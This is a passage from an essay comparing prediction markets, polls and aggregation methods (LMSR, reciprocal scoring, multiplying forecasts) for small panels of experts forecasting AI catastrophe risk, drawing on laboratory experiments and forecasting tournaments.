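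The flat fees address this problem by ensuring that several people with their own evidence report after any scored forecaster, and their evidence gradually outweighs a lie. The number of later reports needed depends on the evidence. If every forecaster has run an equally accurate test with two possible results, the paper's formula requires six, whether the tests are right 60% or 90% of the time.

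With ten experts, the last six would receive flat fees, so at most four could be paid for accuracy. If the market has a 10% chance of ending after each report, each of those four has only a 53% chance of being scored. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with enough trusted forecasters could put them at the end. This would require six more people with independent evidence, and ten are already hard to find in this field.

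The proof that honesty is an equilibrium relies on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and everyone knows this.
- They share a common prior.
- Different evidence always leads to a different probability, so others can work out a forecaster's evidence from her report.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's evidence is independent of another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, and no single piece is overwhelming.

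Experts on AI risk probably violate the second condition, because their disagreements have lasted, and the fourth, because many of them have read the same papers. Suppose Ruth believes the probability is 20% but expects the last forecaster to dismiss her evidence and report 5%. If the market's current probability is 10%, she expects to lose 7.7 by reporting 20% and to gain 1.7 by reporting 5%. The market pays forecasters for agreeing with later reports, so it rewards accuracy only to the extent that those reports move towards the truth.

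Forecasters can also agree to repeat the starting probability of 10%, which reveals nothing useful and earns them nothing from the scoring rule. Someone who reports 20% loses 3.7 when the rest go back to 10%, so nobody has a reason to be the first to report something different. Srinivasan and colleagues cannot rule out this equilibrium, and can say only that it should be unattractive because honest forecasting pays more.

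That is less reassuring for ten people who know each other. If they all agreed to report 99% and the market lasted long enough, the first would collect 222 units for moving the probability from 10% and could share the money with the others. The sponsor's loss is still limited, as in an ordinary LMSR. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the mechanism on real people.

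### Adding a chat to the market

A market that settles itself produces a number without reasons, and people can misread each other's numbers. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, illustrate this with a case that amounts to three equally likely theories, the first of which is true. One expert can rule out the second theory, and another can rule out the third. Each therefore gives the first theory a 50% chance, although they could prove it by combining what they know.

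If the forecasters exchange only probabilities, the result depends on what they assume about each other's evidence. If they think they have ruled out different theories, they reach 100%. If they wrongly think they have the same evidence, they stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle at about 69%. An outsider who sees only the final number can't tell which assumption they made.

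Osipov and Osipov propose combining a play-money market with a public chat. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money, and the market closes only after a set period without trading. The contract then pays out at random, with a probability equal to the final price. The organiser asks participants to trade as if the truth would settle the market and to post their evidence in a form that others can check. At the end, the organiser can exchange the play money for real rewards.

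Suppose the price is 0.10 and Ruth has test results that would convince the others to raise it to 0.20. She buys 50 contracts at 0.10 and then posts the results. The price rises to 0.20, so each contract now has a 20% chance of paying, and her expected gain is 5 units. If she buys without posting anything, the others keep their estimate and sell until the price is back at 0.10. She therefore earns money by publishing her evidence, whereas in an ordinary market she might gain by hiding it.

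Osipov and Osipov cite an experiment in which people traded on the order in which three genes activate each other. The market failed to pool participants' clues in half the cases when the clues were private, but the final price matched the evidence every time when all the clues were public. This result supports publishing evidence, but the experiment did not test whether people would volunteer their evidence or whether the random draw works.

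The theory requires enough uninformed traders to push an unsupported price back, and a panel of ten experts has few or none. It also assumes that unproven claims don't affect anyone's beliefs. Osipov and Osipov argue that their system would still work if such assumptions failed, but they call these arguments "not completely rigorous". Ruth may also be unable to post her tests if they belong to her employer.

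The draw itself rewards agreement, because any price can sustain itself, as in a chain that never reaches the event. A persuasive but false argument pays as well as a true one unless somebody refutes it before the market closes. Participants can profit from refuting it by trading first and then posting the rebuttal. The sponsor can also read the chat and judge whether the evidence supports the price.

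### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say. If that group tends to be right, the best way to predict its answer may be to study the question itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages, they discussed the questions in teams and revised their own forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for well-explained reasoning. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. They received a higher reciprocal score when these predictions were more accurate.

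The groups remained far apart on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the medians for extinction by 2100 were still 1% and 6% when participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

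More discussion might not have helped. The 22 people in the institute's later study each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger says they largely understood each other's arguments by the end but converged very little.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The table shows median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Whole group | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
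|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If a high reciprocal score indicates good judgement, this is a reason to trust the lower figures. Hadshar notes some evidence that the scores are associated with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether the same holds for forecasts about 2100. The top fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

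Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed many forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known their colleagues' opinions. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would help anyone whose own estimate was close to the superforecasters' low median to predict that median.

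Reciprocal scoring therefore pays forecasters for predicting the other group's forecast, which rewards accuracy only if that forecast is close to the truth. Asking forecasters for their own estimate as well lets them dissent without losing money. If Ruth believes the probability is 20% and expects the other group to say 5%, she can report both numbers. But she earns nothing for her own estimate, even if she spent weeks finding the evidence for it.

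Group size is also a problem for a panel of ten, which would have to split into two groups of five. With the experts' forecasts for A, the median of a group of five could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on its members. An expert's payment would therefore depend heavily on how the organiser divided the panel and on how well she knew the five people in the other group.

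## Trading compared with polling and averaging in small groups

An organiser can instead poll the ten experts, asking each for a probability and combining the answers. The experts don't need a counterparty or a stake, and those who would never trade can still contribute. Researchers have compared polls and markets on the same problems, mostly with students in laboratories and sometimes with hundreds of volunteers forecasting real events. Polls are often at least as accurate as markets, but their accuracy depends heavily on how the organiser combines the answers.

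### Three students and a coin

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, gave groups of three Caltech students a problem with a known solution. The experimenters randomly picked one of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. In a harder version, the experimenters flipped three coins whose order the students didn't know, so there were eight possible results instead of two.

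Each group used two of four mechanisms, for eight periods each. The mechanisms were an order book, a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a parimutuel market and an iterated poll. In the poll, everyone stated probabilities five times and saw the group's average between rounds.

The experimenters had seen every flip, so they could calculate the forecast that all the evidence justified. The error in the table is the distance between each mechanism's forecast and that one (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The last two columns show how often the mechanism's forecast was closer to the full-evidence forecast than that of someone who knew the coins but had seen no flips.

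| | Error, two states | Error, eight states | Beat the known odds, two states | Beat the known odds, eight states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 38% | 0% |
| LMSR | 0.419 | 0.527 | 36% | 25% |
| Parimutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39% | 4% |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 41% | 31% |

With two states, the order book and the poll were practically tied, and the LMSR's error was larger, but not significantly so at the 5% level. With eight states, the poll clearly beat the order book and the parimutuel market. Its lead over the LMSR could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), but the LMSR's lead over the order book was significant. In the version published in 2010, the poll also outperforms the order book when information is complex.

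Each error in the table comes from only four groups, or twelve students, so one confused person could affect it considerably. The poll had the smallest error, but every mechanism did badly. With two states, someone who ignored all the flips would say 30% and never be wrong by more than 10 points, because the right answer always lies between 20% and 40%. The poll was wrong by 19 points on average.

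### Why the poll did well

The poll paid all three students the same amount, which depended on their final average. If that average gave probability *p* to the result that occurred, each student in the eight-state version received

ln(*p*) − ln(1/8) dollars.

Each student gained 0.69 if the group's final forecast gave the true result a 25% chance, and lost 0.92 if it gave 5%. The sponsor gave every student the full payoff that a single LMSR trader would get for moving the forecast to that final value in one trade.

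Healy and colleagues think this shared payment discouraged bluffing. They counted the participants who first moved the forecast away from the right answer and later back towards it. There were 14 in the order book, 12 in the parimutuel market, 5 in the LMSR and 3 in the poll.

Participants in the poll and the LMSR were also paid to take part, on average 26 to 35 cents each per period. In the unsubsidised parimutuel market, nobody traded in 9 of the 32 periods with eight states.

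With eight contracts, the students using the order book also had too many markets to follow. They made 2.6 trades a minute, down from 5.0 with one contract, and 46% of those trades were in the two busiest contracts. The students could have calculated two of the eight probabilities exactly without any private evidence, yet the order book's prices for those two were less accurate than any other mechanism's. The poll, by contrast, required everyone to give a number for every state.

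Averaging also limited the harm one confused student could do. With two states, 28 final reports in the poll were worse than average, but only 8 of the poll's group forecasts were. In the LMSR, where the last person's report is the group's forecast, 18 group forecasts were worse than average.

The last three advantages should carry over to ten experts on AI risk, but the shared payment would either be expensive or weaken the incentive to do research. Suppose the organiser scores the group's final average for A against a starting forecast of 10%. If *b* is 100 for each expert and the average ends at 20%, the organiser owes 693 units if A happens, ten times what an LMSR would owe for the same change. Cutting *b* to 10 would lower the cost, but Ruth's expected gain from research that moves the forecast to 20% would fall from 4.44 units to 0.44, and the other nine experts would expect the same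 gain without doing any research.

Lasting disagreement creates a further problem, because each expert expects to gain most if the average equals their own probability. Suppose the experts have finished learning from each other and are about to report for the last time. The two at 40% and 65% report 100% to raise the average, and the seven below 25% report 0% to lower it. The expert at 25% reports 50%, which brings the average to exactly 25%, and nobody can then gain by changing their report. If everyone had reported honestly, the average would have been 19%.

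This is the same 25% as in Manski's model, because here too only the side each person takes matters. The students had little reason to behave this way, because they all knew how the coins worked and differed only in the flips they had seen.

### Specialists who each see part of the picture

Experts on AI risk tend to know one area well. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) describes a laboratory task in which forecasters also had partial knowledge. In the simpler version, three students forecast three related yes/no variables, which have eight possible combinations. The experimenters drew ten sample combinations from the true distribution. One student saw the results for the first two variables, another for the last two, and the third for the first and last. In the harder version, six students forecast eight variables, which have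 256 combinations.

Ledyard reports the results in his chapter of the book Hahn and Tetlock edited. As a baseline, the experimenters had students work alone and paid them by a scoring rule. With three variables, about two-thirds of the students came closer to the right distribution than someone who knew the set-up but had seen no samples would have. Fewer than 5% did as well as they could have by calculating perfectly from their own samples. With eight variables, most did worse than someone with no samples would have.

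The groups then tried three kinds of market, each for 12 minutes at a time.

| | Three people, three variables | Six people, eight variables |
|---|---|---|
| A separate order book for each variable | Mostly worse than one person alone | Mostly worse than one person alone |
| Call market with conditional contracts | Better than both | No clear improvement |
| Market maker with conditional contracts | Some improvement | Clearly the best |

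Ledyard remarks that asking one randomly chosen student what he thought would have worked better than running the order books. Very little trading took place in the order books. The market maker, which used the scoring rule Hanson devised for the LMSR, did best in the harder version but was still less accurate than a single participant who calculated correctly.

The relative entropies support this ranking but not a precise estimate of the differences. Ledyard's graphs for the market maker cover only 8 trials with three variables and 17 with eight. A single person is also a weak baseline, because the average of several people's reports is usually more accurate than a report chosen at random.

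Together with Healy and colleagues' results, this is a strong reason not to list many contracts in an order book for a small group. In both experiments, order books performed poorly when there were many states, and a market maker helped. If the ten experts traded on A, B and C, they would face eight states, as both sets of three students did.

### Multiplying forecasts instead of averaging them

In *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001) combined people's reports using a method suited to separate pieces of evidence. Their task had ten equally likely states. For each period, the experimenters filled an urn with three balls for the true state and one for each of the other nine. Each participant privately saw a few draws, usually three, made with replacement.

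Suppose Ruth draws one ball, and it is for state F. Three of the twelve balls are for the true state and one is for each other state, so she now gives F a 25% chance and each other state 8.3%. Daniel independently draws a ball for F too and reaches the same probabilities. Their average for F is still 25%, although two such draws should make them more confident than one.

Multiplication gets this right. Multiply the two probabilities for each state, then divide by the total so that they add up to 1:

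0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 9 × 0.083²) = 50%.

Reports also depend on people's attitude to risk. A cautious person reports probabilities that are more even than her beliefs, to avoid a very bad score. Chen and colleagues correct for this by raising each person's probabilities to a power before multiplying them across people. If a cautious participant reports 20% for F and 8.9% for each of the other states, a power of 2 raises her 20% to 36% once her probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. For someone who loves risk and exaggerates, the power is below 1.

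To find these powers, the experimenters first ran a call market on the same kind of urn. They gave a higher power to participants whose holdings were worth more relative to their risk. They also adjusted all the powers for how cautious the traders were as a group. Exactly one of the ten contracts pays, so the traders are cautious if the contracts' prices add up to less than that payment.

Stanford students took part in five sessions at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. The table gives the average relative entropy between each forecast and the forecast that all the draws justified, so lower values are better.

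| Session | People | No information | Call market | Best individual | Reports multiplied | Reports multiplied with powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.69 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.64 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The call market did worse than the best individual in four of the five sessions, and multiplying the individual reports together usually did far better than either. The case for raising the reports to powers before multiplying is weaker, since plain multiplication did slightly better in session 2 (0.207 against 0.214) and much better in session 4. The market and the reports also used different draws, and the market's figures come from only 3 to 10 periods per session.

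The method relies on each person's evidence being independent of everyone else's once the true state is fixed. If Ruth and Daniel had both seen the same ball, the right answer would be 25%, but multiplication would still give 50%. If all ten experts reported seeing that one ball, multiplication would give 99.98%. It would overcount evidence in much the same way if ten experts had all read the same evaluation of an AI model.

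Multiplication also requires the right starting probability. The urn's ten states were equally likely, but nobody knows what probability of A the experts should have started from before seeing any evidence. If they all started from the same probability and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are the product of their ten odds, divided nine times by the starting odds. The table applies this formula to their forecasts, which range from 2% to 65%.

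| Assumed starting probability of A | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 220 million |
| 20% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 99.9% |

If the starting point is 50%, every low forecast counts as new evidence against A, but if it is 5%, most of the forecasts count as new evidence for A. No sponsor could use a result that depends so much on the starting point, so the method that won in the laboratory is close to useless for A. The average (19%) and the median (11%) leave some independent evidence unused, but neither can fall outside the range of the experts' forecasts.

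### Tournaments on real events

Larger tests have used questions about world politics. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a forecasting tournament in which the Good Judgment Project, a team led by academics, recruited thousands of volunteers. The project put some volunteers in play-money markets and others in polls. Poll participants could update their probabilities at any time, and a formula combined their latest forecasts. The project called the top 2% of each season's forecasters superforecasters.

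*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these groups on 136 questions in the final season. The table shows Brier scores, which range from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50% to a yes/no question scores 0.5.

| | Superforecasters | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Poll of teams | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

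Replacing a large ordinary crowd with a small elite one improved accuracy by about 21%. Replacing the market with a poll had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The comparison between markets and polls is also confounded, because poll participants worked in teams and could discuss the questions while the traders worked alone, and many of the superforecasters had chosen which system to join.

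Even the small crowds here had more than 120 people. Atanasov and colleagues also tested polls of only some of the ten elite teams. A simple average of all ten teams scored 0.166. With two teams, or 24 to 28 people, it scored 0.176 on average, still much better than the 0.228 for a simple average of the ordinary crowd. So a group only two or three times as large as the ten experts lost little accuracy. But these people had earned their places with accurate forecasts on about a hundred questions a season, whereas experts on AI risk get theirs through research or professional standing.

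The same project separately tested two market designs, a comparison that matters more to an organiser who has already decided on trading. It randomly assigned about 1,340 people to an order book or an LMSR. Over 147 questions, the LMSR scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245 (lower is better), a significant difference. The LMSR's advantage was largest soon after a question opened. It also tended to be larger on questions with few traders, though this relationship was weak. The median question had 80 traders in the order book and 74 in the LMSR, so a market of ten would have fewer traders than nearly all of these.

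### Asking traders what they think

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared market prices with the stated beliefs of the same people. They used one of the project's order-book markets, with 535 participants and 113 yes/no questions. Participants had to state the probability of an event before they could place an order. The researchers then combined those probabilities using increasingly complex methods.

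| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the line above it | 0.210 |

The simple average did clearly worse than the market. The full formula did slightly better than the market, but not significantly. Averaging the price with the formula's result did significantly better than the price alone, so the stated beliefs contained information that the price did not reflect.

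The biggest gain after removing old forecasts came from weighting people by their past accuracy. An organiser cannot yet do that for forecasts of AI catastrophes, and without that weighting the beliefs scored 0.249, worse than the market price. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* cites a 2017 result in which markets were more accurate than the plain averages of polls across 261 events. Much of the polls' good performance in these tournaments depended on track records that AI experts don't have.

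The last step also needs care. Dana and colleagues pushed each combined probability *p* towards 0 or 1 with the formula

*p*<sup>*a*</sup> ÷ (*p*<sup>*a*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>),

setting *a* to 2. The reason for doing so is that an average is too timid when people hold different pieces of evidence. It is a milder version of multiplication. Applied to the ten experts' average of 19%, it gives 5%. With *a* at 1.32, the value that Atanasov and colleagues used for superforecasters, it gives 13%. Both values come from earlier questions about politics, most of which were settled within months. For a disaster that most experts think unlikely, the adjustment always makes the risk look smaller, and nobody knows whether it should.

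Stated beliefs did better relative to the market price when the spread between buying and selling offers was wide and when resolution was a long way off. Both conditions would apply to a market on A. In Dana and colleagues' statistical model with no spread, beliefs are more accurate than the price when resolution is more than about three months away. With a spread of 10 points, like the one between 0.08 and 0.18 in the ten experts' order book, the threshold falls to about seven weeks. A runs for years, far beyond the range of those data, but the trend favours asking experts for their beliefs over having them trade.

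However, the participants could see the market's prices and offers when they stated their beliefs, so some of the accuracy of those beliefs may have come from the market. A poll without a market might do worse. If the ten experts do trade, the organiser should ask for a probability on the order form, and should also ask the experts who haven't placed an order.

### Where trading has the advantage

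Companies often need forecasts from a handful of employees. In *Institutional Forecasting*, Van Bruggen, Spann and colleagues (2006) compared thin play-money markets in such settings with a survey whose answers the researchers combined and with the judgement of the single best-informed person.

The results depended on how much the participants' knowledge differed. When they had similar information, like sales representatives making a routine forecast, none of the three methods (the market, the combined survey and the single informant) was more accurate than the others. When they had different information, like marketers and engineers forecasting sales of a new product, the market was the most accurate, followed by the combined survey and then the single informant.

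This seems to contradict Healy and colleagues, whose students also had different information and did no better with an order book than with a poll. But in that poll the students saw the group's average and could revise their answers four times, while the employees' survey gave them no chance to learn from each other. A likely explanation is that people with different knowledge need some way to exchange it, and that a price can provide one when nothing else does. If so, showing the ten experts each other's forecasts and reasons might bring much of the benefit of trading.

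This exchange doesn't always happen in markets either. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several later experiments that found substantial mispricing with a single asset, a simple case in which earlier markets had seemed to pool private clues well.

### From urns to AI risk

In all three laboratory tasks, the participants knew exactly how the experimenters had produced the evidence. If two students disagreed about a coin, they had seen different flips or someone had miscalculated. Once they shared their flips, a correct calculation would give them the same answer.

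Experts on AI risk often have the same evidence but interpret it through different models of the world. Suppose all ten have read every public report on the break-ins of 2026. One camp thinks that such incidents will grow as AI systems become more capable, and gives A a 30% chance. The other thinks that companies will learn to contain them, and gives it 2%. Neither camp has private evidence to reveal. If the organiser invites five members from each camp, the average and the median are both 16%, but inviting seven from the first and three from the second raises the average to 22% and the median to 30%. A poll at least shows the organiser that there are two camps, whereas a market price of 0.16 could equally come from ten people who agree.

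The laboratory results on participation are more likely than the error figures to carry over to expert forecasts of AI risk. An order book fails when three people have to watch eight contracts, and it would probably fail with three experts too. In an LMSR, a single careless participant can ruin the last price whatever the subject. The error figures mean little outside the laboratory, and methods that depend on independent evidence or known starting odds, such as multiplication, are of little use there.

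Researchers already poll experts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts repeatedly and doesn't ask them to trade. Researchers can ask a standing panel about events in the next year as well as distant ones, so its members gradually build the track records needed to weight their forecasts. But those records are useful only if the short-range questions are similar enough to the long-range ones.

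An organiser could test which method suits her own panel by running a market and a poll side by side on questions that resolve quickly, but she would need a great many questions. In Dana and colleagues' data, the full formula beat the price by 0.017 on the Brier scale, and 113 questions were too few to distinguish that difference from chance. She would need about 210 if the average difference and variability were the same. Even at one question a week, a panel of ten experts would take about four years, and by then contract A would be close to its deadline.
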